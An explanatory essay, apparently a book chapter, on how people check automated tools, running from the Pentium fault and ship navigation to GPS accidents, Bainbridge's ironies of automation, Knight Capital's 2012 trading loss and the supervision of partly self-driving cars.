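Pentium owners learned about the fault without understanding the circuit or finding a wrong answer themselves. They could do so because every chip with the same faulty table gave the same wrong answer to the same division. Nicely could send his example to a stranger, who could try it on another Pentium and get the same result. By testing a few chips, people could learn something about millions of others. Users of any standard device depend on this kind of testing, mostly by people they don't know.

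The testing applies only to devices that work the same way. If someone types 2 + 3 × 4, many simple calculators add first and display 20, while most scientific calculators multiply first and display 14. Neither machine is broken, but a person used to one may misread the other. Thimbleby (2000), in *Calculators are needlessly bad*, examined a calculator typical of its time and found its design confusing and its documentation inadequate.

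Comparing two copies of the same device does not help either. Nicely's three Pentiums agreed with one another, and he needed older processors to show that all three were wrong. Users also depend on who does the testing and whether the testers publish what they find. Intel already knew about the fault when Nicely reported it, but most users heard of it only after independent researchers posted their results.

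Finally, other people's tests don't cover the user's own mistakes. Intel's engineers or a professor in Virginia can test whether a machine multiplies correctly, but not whether the office manager typed the right price for her chairs. LaCour and colleagues' second experiment included a problem on which the calculator worked properly. Students had to simplify −5.25², which equals −27.5625 because the minus sign applies after the squaring. Only 7 of 120 students got it right. Most squared 5.25 correctly on the calculator but left off the minus sign.

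## From paper maps to satellite navigation

A map's user can often see the places it shows, so she can check it by looking around. If it shows a church beside a bridge and she can see the bridge but no church, she has misread the map, the map is wrong, or she is at a different bridge. Sailors made this kind of comparison routine long before satellite navigation.

### Fixing a ship's position

The anthropologist Edwin Hutchins studied that routine aboard US Navy ships in the 1980s. His *Cognition in the Wild* (1995) treats the whole navigation team as one system for computing the ship's position. When a ship enters harbour, a sailor points a telescopic sight at a landmark, such as a lighthouse, and reads off its bearing, which is its direction in degrees. Another team member, the plotter, then draws a line through the lighthouse on the chart at that angle. The ship must be somewhere on that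 line. A bearing on a second landmark gives a second line, and the ship is where the two cross.

Two bearing lines will cross somewhere even if one of them is wrong. Suppose the sailor reads 167 degrees instead of 157 for a landmark three miles away. The mistake moves the line by about half a mile, but the two lines still cross neatly, so the chart looks fine. Seifert and Hutchins explain in *Learning from Error* that Navy navigators therefore always use three lines. Even with good bearings, the three lines rarely meet exactly, so they form a small triangle, which a bad bearing makes bigger.

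The triangle doesn't show which bearing is wrong. According to teaching notes from the University of Washington (2005), navigators take the centre of a small triangle as the ship's position, or the corner closest to a danger such as shallow water. They report a large triangle as a poor fix or no fix, and may take a fourth bearing to resolve the uncertainty. An extra bearing can also test the map. In an example from MapTools' *Plotting additional bearings to confirm a location*, a hiker stands on a lake shore, but her two bearings cross away from the shoreline on the map. A third bearing helps her decide whether she took a poor sighting or the mapmaker drew the shore in the wrong place.

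A fault that affects every bearing equally is harder to deal with. Starpath's *Bearing Fix Accuracy* explains that if a compass reads too high by the same amount each time, the triangle grows, but its centre is still accurate when the three bearings are 120 degrees apart. If the ship and the three landmarks all lie on one circle, however, the three lines meet at a single point in the wrong place, and there is no triangle to show the error.

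Seifert and Hutchins saw surprisingly many mistakes aboard these ships, but the teams caught nearly all of them. To catch a mistake, someone had to be able to see it or its effects, expect something different, and be paying attention. Having a different job from the person who made the mistake also helped. The sailor at the sight could treat a bearing as three digits to read out, while the plotter had to think of it as a direction. Plotters had usually worked at the sights earlier in their careers, so they could often guess what had gone wrong.

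A navigator also needs a rough idea of the answer beforehand. SAIL Magazine describes how sailors used to estimate their position from their course and distance sailed, then adjust for tide and wind. If a fix was far from the estimate, they rechecked both. Without an estimate, they could not tell whether a fix was any good. The estimate served the same purpose as the office manager's rough figure of 18,000 for her chairs.

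### Seventeen miles off course

The Global Positioning System (GPS) made much of this work seem unnecessary. A GPS receiver continuously calculates its position from satellite signals, usually far more accurately than a person can by hand. The cruise ship *Royal Majesty* ran aground after its receiver failed and nobody checked the GPS position against another source.

On 10 June 1995, a ship carrying 1,509 people from Bermuda to Boston ran aground near Nantucket Island, about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Safety Recommendation* (1997) traced the accident to the antenna cable of the ship's satellite navigation receiver, which had come loose about 52 minutes after the ship left port. The receiver then started estimating the position from the ship's compass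 and speed, without accounting for the wind and current that were pushing the ship sideways. It signalled the change with a one-second alarm and a few small letters on a screen behind the main console. No one noticed the letters for the rest of the voyage, about 34 hours.

The ship had an automatic check for this kind of error. The autopilot made its own estimate of the position and would sound a loud alarm if this differed from the GPS position by more than 200 metres (NTSB, 1998). Lützhöft and Dekker (2002), in *On Your Watch*, show that the alarm stayed silent because the autopilot's estimate used the same compass and speed readings as the GPS receiver's and was regularly restarted from the receiver's position. The two positions therefore agreed however far the ship drifted, just as a rigged calculator gives the same wrong answer when a sum is retyped.

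The officers had independent evidence of the ship's position. A second receiver nearby used Loran-C, a separate radio system that was accurate in that area. Several officers said they had looked at both displays, but they plotted only the GPS positions on the chart, and a gap of several miles isn't obvious from two sets of coordinates. Then the chief officer saw a buoy on the radar exactly where he expected the buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes. It was a different buoy, which marked a shoal, and the sun's glare kept him from identifying it by eye. The next buoy never appeared, but the second officer told the captain he had seen it. When lookouts later reported unexpected lights and then blue and white water ahead, the second officer did nothing.

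The NTSB blamed the officers' overreliance on the equipment, as well as poor training and poor design. Lützhöft and Dekker object that these events look like warnings only to someone who knows how the voyage ended. The GPS had worked well for years, and each officer had watched his colleagues trust it.

Their objection explains why the officers stopped checking, but it doesn't show that checking was a waste of time. Suppose plotting the Loran-C position cost $5 of an officer's time and would have caught the error nine times in ten. With $7 million at stake, the check would have been worth making if the chance of such an error was more than about one in 1.3 million.

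### From a map to one turn at a time

The *Royal Majesty*'s officers had a chart with their route on it, but many drivers now have only a voice and a small screen. *Using spontaneous eye blink-related brain activity to investigate cognitive load* lists three jobs that phone navigation takes over: working out where the user is, planning the route and giving directions at each turn. A driver with a paper map has to do all three herself. In Kirschner's terms, she offloads her memory of the roads onto the map, while a driver who follows spoken directions has outsourced the choice of route.

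Suppose a driver using a paper map plans to follow the coast, cross a bridge and turn inland at a church. If she reaches the church without crossing a bridge, she knows something is wrong. A driver using satellite navigation who hears "turn right in 200 metres" can see whether there is a road on the right and whether a sign forbids the turn, and he can refuse to take it. But he can't judge whether the road is a sensible route to his destination unless he knows where it goes and what the alternatives were.

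Google Maps, the standard example of a tool in later arguments about AI, shows the whole route before the journey and often a few alternatives. A driver can get some of what a paper map would have given her if she studies these routes, but not if she just sets off and listens for the next turn.

An experiment in *Relationships between Methods for Presenting Information on Navigation Tools* suggests that showing people a route discourages them from looking for one. Participants whose device displayed a route to the goal followed it, and were worse at recognising scenes from their walk than participants who had a paper map with no route marked.

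### What people remember of the way

In an early comparison published in 2008, Toru Ishikawa and three colleagues had three groups of people walk six routes. One group used GPS, another used paper maps, and the third had no aid, but an experimenter had already led them along each route once. At the end of each walk, participants pointed towards the starting point and drew the route. According to Dahmani and Bohbot (2020), in *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation*, the GPS group did worse at both tasks than the group with no aid.

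That difference is hard to interpret, because the group with no aid had walked every route twice. The comparison with paper maps is fairer. The British Psychological Society reports that GPS users also did worse than map users, and that the researchers suggested several reasons. Participants weren't used to the device, and its screen was often too small to show both their own position and the destination. It also kept updating, which encouraged them to look down instead of around. The first two reasons probably matter less now than in 2008, because phones have become larger and more familiar. Nova (2008), in *GPS versus maps versus direct experience*, thought the third was important, and recalled an earlier experiment in which people were puzzled when the screen didn't match their surroundings.

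In these experiments, people walked routes with a device in hand. Louisa Dahmani and Véronique Bohbot asked whether years of using GPS also make people worse at finding their way without it. They tested 50 people aged 19 to 35 who drove in Montreal at least four days a week, and used detailed questions to estimate each person's lifetime hours of GPS use.

The participants then explored two virtual mazes. In one, twelve paths led out from a central platform, surrounded by landmarks such as pyramids and a pond. The paths appeared in pairs, and participants had to learn which path in each pair held an object. The experimenters then paired the paths differently. Someone who had learned that the object lay a little to the right of the pyramids could still find it, but someone who had learned to go left on seeing the pyramids would often go wrong. In the other maze, the experimenters also asked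 participants to draw a map and counted the landmarks they had noticed.

People who had used GPS more tended to do slightly worse. Dahmani and Bohbot measured this with correlations, which run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship. Lifetime hours of GPS use correlated at −0.22 with scores on the first test after the paths were paired differently, −0.22 with map quality and −0.26 with the number of landmarks noticed. A correlation of −0.22 means that differences in GPS use account for about 5 per cent of the variation in scores. Of the 33 correlations they calculated between GPS habits and performance in this group, 9 were statistically significant, compared with about two expected by chance alone.

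About three years later they invited everyone back, and 13 came. Those who had used GPS for more hours in the meantime declined more in map drawing (correlation −0.52) and on the second test in the first maze (−0.68). These correlations are large but very imprecise, because so few people returned. The second could plausibly be anywhere from −0.91 to −0.10, and the combined score for both tests in that maze showed no clear relationship with hours of use.

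A correlation can't show by itself which thing caused the other. People who get lost easily might use GPS more, or people with little interest in their surroundings might both use GPS and overlook landmarks. Dahmani and Bohbot think the first explanation is unlikely because heavy users didn't rate their sense of direction any lower. But these ratings were a poor guide to ability in their data. They were unrelated to performance in the second maze, and in the first maze people who rated themselves highly did worse on the tests. Someone could be bad at finding their way, use GPS for that reason and still believe they have a good sense of direction. Dahmani and Bohbot warn against strong conclusions from the follow-up and call for a larger study.

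By contrast, a 2025 study, *GPS navigation assistance is associated with driving mobility in older drivers*, found that healthy older adults who used GPS more rated their sense of direction lower but did no worse on objective tests of navigation. The study suggests that GPS use may depend more on confidence than on ability. It also notes that these drivers may have developed their skills before GPS was common, so the result doesn't rule out an effect on people who grew up with it.

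In their 2026 review, Florean and colleagues conclude that people who pay little attention to their surroundings remember them less well and have more trouble when navigation technology is unavailable. They also cite evidence that devices designed to help people form a mental map can assist them without causing these problems. Adding information alone may not be enough. In *This is not the way*, Yüksel, Boogaart and Weisberg (2025) gave people compass-like direction cues in virtual reality and found that the cues did not help them learn the layout better.

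There is fairly good evidence that people learn less about a route when a device guides them, but only weak evidence of a lasting loss of general navigational ability. Learning less about a route still makes it harder to check the device's instructions. Drivers would check an instruction against landmarks and their sense of direction, which they may never acquire if they follow a device along the same road every week.

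### Accidents in the news

Most wrong turns waste a few minutes, but Lin, Kuehl and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding "Death by GPS"*, studied cases with far more serious consequences. No police force or agency they contacted kept a list, so they borrowed a method from public health and searched a database of English-language news for reports from 2010 onwards. They found 408 relevant articles, and after removing opinion columns and repeat reports of the same event, they had 158 incidents. Two researchers with training in geography and computing then sorted these by type and cause.

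The reports described 52 deaths. Ninety of the incidents were crashes, and in 31 a vehicle got stranded or stuck. Another 25 were long detours, including one by a group of skiers who were heading for the Alpine resort of La Plagne and arrived in Plagne, 715 kilometres away. In the remaining 12, people drove on the wrong side of the road or trespassed.

The researchers identified a technical cause in about 120 cases. In 64 of these, the device had missing or incorrect information about the road, most often its width or surface, or the height of a bridge. For example, its map might include a road but not show that a lorry wouldn't fit. Unclear instructions or displays contributed to 18 cases, as did unsuitable or poorly explained route choices. A Canadian couple chose the "shortest path" option in Nevada and ended up on a barely maintained road. They were stranded for 49 days, and the husband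 died.

In many of these cases the driver could have seen the problem, since signs give the height of low bridges and mud is visible through the windscreen. One woman who drove into a swamp said she didn't know the area and had assumed the road was all right. Where the reports gave enough information to tell, 78 per cent of incidents involved people from outside the area. This fits Seifert and Hutchins's observation that people need some expectation of the right answer to notice a wrong one. It doesn't prove that strangers run a greater risk per journey, because people probably use navigation more when they are away from home.

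Other drivers would have found the directions much harder to check. One man, driving at night, was told to turn right at a junction where a road onto a motorway ran beside a railway line, and he turned onto the tracks. Ten kilometres later he jumped out before a train destroyed his car. Lin and colleagues blame the instruction, which was ambiguous at such a complicated junction. In three other cases where someone drove along a railway line beside a road, they suspect that the display misled the driver. Satellite positions are slightly inaccurate, so navigation software usually moves the car's symbol to the nearest road. The screen would then have shown those drivers on the road, and looking at it again would only have reassured them.

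Distraction was a separate danger. It played a part in 21 of the fatal incidents, and in five of those the driver was using a feature that wasn't needed for the journey, such as zooming in on the map. A driver who looks down for a second to check the device may miss a cyclist.

News reports can't show how often any of this happens, because nobody knows how many journeys went well or how many accidents went unreported. Journalists prefer deaths and strange stories, so the reports overrepresent those incidents. But when a driver dies alone, there may be no one to say what directions the device gave. Nearly all the reports came from five English-speaking countries. Lin and colleagues also point out that navigation devices have probably saved many lives, for instance by guiding people to emergency help.

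The reports are more useful for showing how these accidents differ from others. In the news reports, 57 per cent of crashes involved a single vehicle, compared with 15 per cent in a representative American sample. Collisions with buildings, walls, guardrails and overhead bridges made up 42 per cent of the reported crashes and less than 2 per cent of the American sample. The two sets of data aren't directly comparable, and unusual crashes are more likely to make the news. But the differences are large, and are what one would expect if drivers were following directions onto roads that didn't suit their vehicles.

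### Advice that people follow without checking

A navigation device doesn't steer the car, but if a driver takes every turn it suggests, it in effect determines where the car goes. A woman in Belgium who set out for a nearby railway station did all the driving herself, but ended up in Croatia by following her device's directions. This makes it hard to divide technology neatly into things that advise and things that act.

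Following directions without checking each one is usually sensible, because they are mostly right and a driver in a strange city has little to test them against. Under the rule for when a check is worth making, she should save her attention for the turns where a mistake would have serious consequences. For this she needs to know that her van is three metres high, or that a dirt road may become impassable after heavy rain, but she doesn't need to know how satellites work or to have memorised the route. Inuit hunters in northern Canada, whom Dahmani and Bohbot discuss, traditionally find their way by wind, snowdrifts and stars. They know that the direct line on a GPS screen may not be safe to travel.

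The driver can also ignore a bad spoken instruction, which has no effect until she turns the wheel. If she has already taken a wrong turn, she can often go back, though not from a flooded track or a railway line. The *Royal Majesty*'s officers had partly given up this control to the autopilot, which was steering towards the shoal and would keep doing so until one of them noticed the mistake and took over.

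## Autopilots and other machines that act, from 1960 to self-driving cars

Machines acted without waiting for a person long before the *Royal Majesty*'s autopilot. In the 1780s James Watt fitted steam engines with governors, which opened and closed a valve to keep the engine's speed steady, and pilots were testing autopilots by the 1910s. The ability to act does not by itself make AI agents unusual. Engineers and psychologists have spent decades studying the people who supervise such machines, and much of their work concerns the time and knowledge a supervisor needs to catch a mistake.

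### Criticism that comes too late

In December 1959 Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gave a lecture about machines that learn. In the published version, *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he attacked the belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it, and that people can therefore always step in and correct it.

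His main example was a program that played checkers. It scored possible moves by factors such as the number of pieces and their freedom to move. From time to time it reviewed past games and changed the weight of each factor to fit the games it had won. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, such a program could beat the person who wrote it.

Wiener accepted that people might eventually understand any machine they could build, but he worried about how long it would take them. A fast machine can finish its task before anyone understands what it is doing, just as a driver may see a wall too late to stop the car. Criticism of the machine, he wrote, "may be ineffective until long after it is relevant".

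Even a supervisor who has time to stop a machine must know that it needs stopping. Wiener compared a supervisor who doesn't know this to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles work but who can't stand up because he can't feel what position his body is in. In another example, the owner of an automated bottle factory sets it to make as many bottles as possible and goes bankrupt before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

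The driver and the factory owner fail for different reasons. The driver can see the wall but has no time to react. The owner has six months and could compare his stock with his sales on any afternoon, but nothing prompts him to. Slowing the factory down would give him more time to notice the problem but wouldn't alert him to it.

Wiener concluded that if people can't interfere with a machine once it has started, they had better be sure they have given it the purpose they really want. He warned that a machine trained on war games might sacrifice the nation's survival to win on points. He also retold W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death in a factory.

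These are fables and thought experiments, not data, but Wiener had identified a check that people can't put off. Someone who starts a fast, irreversible process has to examine the instruction beforehand, whereas an office manager can compare a calculator's answer with her estimate after she sees it.

### The operator left in charge

By the early 1980s, automatic controllers ran much of the work in chemical plants and power stations. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that this often made the human operators' job harder. She pointed out that designers who thought operators unreliable still left them the tasks that the designers couldn't work out how to automate. Operators mostly had to watch the machine and take over when something went wrong.

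Taking over requires skills that fade without practice. An experienced operator can bring a temperature smoothly to a new level with a few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots, corrects too far and overshoots again. An operator who has spent years watching a controller may have become a beginner again. He also has to take over when the plant is already behaving strangely, which takes more skill than usual.

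Knowledge fades too. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were relying on operators who had learned the process by controlling it by hand. Their successors would never have that experience, and classroom teaching without practice wouldn't replace it.

An operator also needs to know what the system is doing, what state the plant is in and what will happen next. Later researchers called this situation awareness. Bainbridge noted that operators of manual plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build it up. Someone who has to take over from a failed controller in a few seconds doesn't have time to do that.

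Watching is no easier. Experiments on vigilance had shown that even highly motivated people can't stay attentive to a display for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. Engineers therefore add alarms, but someone has to notice if the alarms fail. Making operators keep a log doesn't guarantee attention either, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

The controller can even hide a fault. If a pipe slowly clogs, for example, the controller may open a valve wider to keep the flow steady. The operator sees a normal flow until the valve is fully open and the controller can no longer compensate. Bainbridge recommended that automatic systems "fail obviously".

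Bainbridge's most serious objection was that operators can't properly check the computer's decisions. Engineers install a computer because it can weigh more information than a person can, and do it faster. The operator can't repeat the calculation in time to check it, so he can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. But if engineers chose the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough, he has no sound basis for overruling it. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". *The ironies of human factors* (2025) restates her related point that unskilled supervisors wouldn't know what they were looking for.

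She also suggested remedies. Operators could control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator. A process that can fail within seconds needs a reliable automatic response. If engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they shouldn't build the process. If people must check a computer's decisions in detail, it has to make them by methods and at a speed they can follow, even when this is less efficient. Operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training, because they get the least practice.

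Bainbridge's five-page paper reports no experiment of her own. In some of the studies she reviewed, automation also helped. In one, people controlled a single process better by hand, but in a complicated cockpit simulator they did better with an autopilot. In another, pilots planned ahead more during aircraft emergencies when an autopilot was flying, perhaps because they had more time to think.

### Four stages of a task

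Bainbridge mostly compared automatic control with manual control, but designers can also automate part of a task. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides a task into gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, and provides a framework for deciding which of these parts to automate and how far.

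Suppose a nurse is looking after a hospital patient with diabetes, who needs insulin when his blood sugar is too high. The hospital could automate one stage of the work after another:

| Last stage automated | What the machine does | What the nurse still does |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Measures the patient's blood sugar and highlights unusual readings | Works out what the readings mean, chooses a dose and gives it |
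| Analysing it | Combines the readings with the patient's meals and forecasts high blood sugar in an hour | Chooses a dose and gives it |
| Choosing an action | Recommends four units of insulin | Decides whether to accept the recommendation and gives the dose |
| Carrying it out | Pumps the insulin into the patient | Watches the patient and the pump |

A machine can do more or less of the work within each stage. At the third stage, it might list several possible doses, recommend one, or choose one unless the nurse objects. The degree of automation depends on both how many stages a machine performs and how much of each it performs. The stages are partly independent, so a doctor could reach a diagnosis unaided and then let a machine choose the treatment.

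Suppose the sensor has a fault and shows a blood sugar of 15 millimoles per litre, which is high, when the true level is 5, which is normal. Insulin could push the patient's blood sugar dangerously low. A finger-prick test would reveal the fault in about a minute. With any of the first three systems, the nurse could do the test before giving the dose. With the fourth, the insulin may already be in the patient's blood. She can't remove it, but she can give him sugar if she notices in time.

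### What happens when automation fails

In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and two colleagues combined 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation. The experiments used many tasks and measures, and few reported how large their effects were, so Onnasch's team converted the results to ranks.

To illustrate the method with the nurse's patient, imagine an experiment that compares three systems. The first forecasts blood sugar, the second also recommends a dose, and the third also gives the dose. They rank 1, 2 and 3 for degree of automation, and working entirely by hand would rank 0. The experimenters then measure how well nurses control blood sugar with each system. Suppose nurses do significantly better with the second and third systems than with the first, but the second and third don't differ significantly. The systems then rank 1, 2.5 and 2.5 for performance.

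The next step is to calculate how well the two rankings agree, using a correlation for rankings called Kendall's tau. Three systems make three pairs. In two of these pairs, the more automated system has the better result, and the third pair is tied for performance. Tau is the number of agreeing pairs minus the number of opposing pairs, divided by a figure that allows for ties. Here it is 2 ÷ √(3 × 2), or about 0.82. Onnasch and colleagues calculated tau for each experiment and then averaged the results:

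| Outcome | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | 0.509 |
| Performance after it failed | 9 | −0.337 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.294 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.242 |

More automation generally went with better results while the machine worked, but worse results when it failed and people had to do the task by hand. Researchers named this the lumberjack effect, after the saying that taller trees fall harder.

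The experiments behind the averages disagreed a lot. Five of the nine that tested people after a failure found that more automation made them do worse. Of the experiments on situation awareness, five found a loss, four found no effect and two found an improvement. The evidence on workload was weaker still and fell just short of statistical significance.

The ranking method also discards information. A small but statistically significant difference counts as much as a large one, and a real difference can count as a tie if the experiment had too few participants to detect it.

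Onnasch and colleagues then looked at six experiments that compared systems that only analysed information with systems that also chose or recommended an action. In these experiments, the degree of automation had a correlation of 0.68 with performance while the automation worked and −0.90 with performance after it failed. The researchers suggested that people stay more aware of a situation when they have to choose what to do. This is plausible, but only two of the six experiments measured performance after a failure, so the −0.90 is weak evidence for a sharp boundary between the two kinds of system.

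If AI agents differ in kind because their actions take effect before the user checks them, the important change comes at the fourth stage, when a machine begins to carry out actions. The meta-analysis suggests that it comes at the third, when the machine begins to choose them. A nurse who routinely accepts recommended doses may lose track of her patient's condition even though she gives every injection herself. By the same reasoning, satellite navigation had already made this change when it began choosing drivers' turns.

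When a machine chooses the dose, the nurse may become less able to recognise a bad one, and when it also gives the dose, she may lose the chance to stop it. In the rule for when a check is worth making, the first change lowers d, the chance that her check catches a mistake, and the second lowers L, the loss she can still prevent. The experiments mostly measured how well people took over from a machine that had stopped working, so they don't show how often anyone would notice a wrong dose before the pump delivered it.

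### Do professionals behave the same way?

Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who study control rooms with experienced operators, doubted that these results applied to real workplaces. They pointed out in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that only 4 of the 18 experiments had used anyone but students. In one of those four, military personnel did a task outside their expertise. Most of the experiments took place in laboratories, with tasks that students could learn in a few hours.

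The four experiments had mixed results. Airline pilots in a realistic simulator did better with more automation, but the military personnel in the unfamiliar task did worse. The other two experiments, with active-duty military personnel and air traffic controllers, showed no effect on any measured outcome. Jamieson and Skraaning also questioned whether the ranking method could support conclusions about the effects of automation.

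They added that some practitioners had found the idea of levels unhelpful. According to an American aviation report they quoted, several airlines had written policies around fixed levels of automation and later revised them. Pilots can combine an autopilot, an automatic throttle and other features in many ways that don't fall into a simple order. At a 2014 workshop on oil drilling, a speaker asked whether anyone found the levels useful, and nobody said yes.

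This criticism leaves open whether professionals are immune, because only the experiment with air traffic controllers had tested their performance after the automation failed.

*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) described a more realistic test. Expert operators worked in a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator, using a computer system that helped them follow operating procedures. The experiment compared manual work with three degrees of automation. Operators handled faults no worse with more automation, and their situation awareness improved.

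Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, replied that the experiment had tested a fault in the plant rather than a failure of the computer system. A valve didn't close, but the computer system kept working. In the hospital example, the equivalent would be testing how a nurse copes when the patient gets worse rather than when the insulin system gives bad advice. A good assistant could well help people deal with a fault elsewhere.

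Wickens and colleagues also objected that the experiment did not measure routine performance and may have had too few crews to detect a difference. They criticized its measure of situation awareness because operators were asked which readings mattered, something they might know from training, and not what the readings currently were. The operators' own ratings did suggest that they felt further removed from the process when it was more automated.

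*The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2023) continues the dispute, using three aviation events to argue that researchers can define automation failure too narrowly as well as too broadly. For instance, a definition that counted only autopilot breakdowns would leave out the *Royal Majesty*, whose autopilot worked as designed but steered by a wrong position.

The objections to the nuclear experiment are strong, although they come from researchers defending their own theory. They show that the experiment doesn't refute the lumberjack effect, but they add no new evidence that it occurs among professionals. Wickens and colleagues accept that whether it occurs in real workplaces is still an open question. The evidence for the effect is better for people with little training, who may be more like most users of consumer products than nuclear operators are.

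Better displays might reduce the harm. Slides hosted by NASA recommend transparent systems, which show what they are doing in a way that supports situation awareness. Onnasch and colleagues couldn't detect a benefit from clearer displays in their 18 experiments, but they had too little data to rule one out.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, a large American stockbroker, lost more than $460 million because of a software mistake that its staff couldn't diagnose in time. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, investigated. Knight settled without admitting or denying most of the findings in the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

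Knight used a program called SMARS to send customers' orders to stock exchanges. SMARS could divide a large purchase into smaller orders, and it needed to stop sending them once they had bought enough shares. An old part of the program, called Power Peg, had kept count of the shares bought for this purpose. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its computers. In 2005 Knight's programmers moved the counting function elsewhere and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked.

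In late July 2012 Knight installed new software on seven of the eight computers that ran SMARS. A technician failed to copy it to the eighth, and nobody else checked the installation. The new software reused a setting that had once switched on Power Peg. On the eighth computer, that setting still started Power Peg, which would now keep sending orders without counting the shares already bought or sold.

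Knight had some warning before the market opened at 9:30. From about 8:01 a.m., one of its systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and an error described as "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived.

Over the next 45 minutes, the faulty computer turned 212 customer orders into millions of its own. These led to more than 4 million trades in 397 million shares, at about 1,500 trades a second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy. It had also sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own and would have to buy back.

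Senior staff could see that something was wrong as the market opened, because a huge position was building up in an account with a $2 million limit. But their monitoring program didn't display the limit, sound an alarm or stop the orders, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. The account also held trades from several sources, so staff couldn't quickly tell where these were coming from.

While SMARS kept trading, technicians tried to find the cause. In one attempt, they removed the new software from the seven computers where it was working correctly. Those computers then started running Power Peg too, which made the problem worse.

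Knight faced both of Wiener's difficulties. Staff could have disconnected SMARS, but they didn't know it was the source of the trades. They also had very little time, since each minute cost Knight about $10 million on average. That average is rough, because the final loss depended on the prices at which Knight could get rid of the shares.

Checking the installation beforehand would have been far cheaper. Suppose an hour of a second technician's time cost $200 and gave a 90 per cent chance of spotting the missing software. With $460 million at stake, the check would have been worth making if the chance of such a mistake exceeded about one in two million. The SEC concluded that a written procedure requiring a simple double-check could have prevented the losses.

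Other checks had to be automatic, because no person can review 1,500 trades a second. Knight could have compared the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it, or set a limit that stopped all trading when the firm's position became too large. Such a limit would have worked even if nobody understood what had gone wrong, but someone would have had to choose it in advance, knowing roughly how large a normal position was.

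Knight had also missed an earlier chance to learn this. In October 2011 it lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to quote prices in the real market. The company fixed that system but didn't consider whether its other systems could send bad orders.

### Cars that need watching and cars that don't

Knight's staff supervised trading software as part of their jobs, but many people now supervise a machine on the way to work, in a car that partly drives itself. Engineers grade automated driving from level 0, where a person does everything, to level 5, where the car can drive itself anywhere. At level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must keep watching the road and be ready to take over. At level 3, the driver doesn't have to watch while the system is on, but must take over when the system signals. A level 4 car needs no human driver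 within certain limits, such as one part of a city. Waymo's taxis, for instance, carry passengers in several American cities with nobody in the driver's seat.

A level 2 driver has almost exactly the job that Bainbridge described. The driver sits through long periods when nothing goes wrong, then may have a second or two to notice and correct a mistake. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) combined 41 studies that compared level 2 driving with ordinary driving, with 1,482 participants in total. Nineteen of the studies took place on real roads and 22 in simulators.

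In the studies Vasta and Biondi combined, drivers looked away from the road more when the car was partly driving itself. The average difference was 0.513 standard deviations (plausible range 0.294 to 0.733), enough to move a driver from the middle of the group to about the 70th percentile. Some of this was drivers checking the instrument panel to see what the system was doing, but they also looked more at other places away from the road. The results varied a good deal between studies, but Vasta and Biondi found no sign that contrary results had gone unpublished.

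Evidence about other activities, such as texting, is less clear. Drivers in the three groups tested in simulators did more of them, by 0.756 standard deviations. In the seven groups tested on roads, the difference was only 0.109 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. People may take fewer risks in a real car, especially with a researcher beside them, as in nearly all of the road studies.

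Supervising a partially automated car seems to be a different kind of work from driving, but it wasn't less mentally demanding overall. The average difference in workload was negligible, at 0.039 standard deviations. Reaction-time tests suggested slightly more effort at level 2, but this result was small and can be interpreted in more than one way.

None of these measures counts crashes. A driver may look away mostly when the road is clear, and the system may prevent accidents that she would otherwise have had. But if she looks away at the wrong moment, she loses her only chance to catch the car's mistake. She also needs to understand what the system can't handle. If she doesn't know that it may miss a stationary lorry, for example, she has no reason to brake until after the car should have.

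A passenger in a driverless taxi has even less control, but she doesn't have to watch the road, know the software's weaknesses or be able to drive. Engineers have taken over the supervisor's job by testing the car beforehand and designing it to stop safely when it encounters something it can't handle.

### Who answers for the car

In Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 writes the difference between these two kinds of car into law. A person supervising a level 2 car is still its driver, and the police can prosecute her if it speeds or runs a red light. To qualify as self-driving, a car must be able to travel safely and legally without anyone monitoring it or its surroundings in order to intervene. Ministers must set safety principles under which such cars are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

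Each self-driving car must have a company that takes responsibility for how it drives. Some cars will still need a person who can take the controls, whom the Act calls the user-in-charge. While the car is driving itself, she generally can't be prosecuted for how it drives. If the car signals her to take over, it must give her enough time, and she becomes responsible again when that time runs out. She keeps some duties throughout, such as making sure the car is insured. On journeys that need no user-in-charge, a licensed operator oversees the car and everyone inside is just a passenger.

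Under a 2018 law, the insurer normally pays people injured in an accident caused by a self-driving car, and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault. The 2024 Act also makes it an offence to market a car in a way that could mislead people into thinking it can safely drive itself unmonitored. Someone who wrongly believes her car is self-driving will stop supervising it while still being legally responsible for it. In 2025 the government said it planned to bring the whole Act into force in the second half of 2027, so there is little evidence yet of how well it works.

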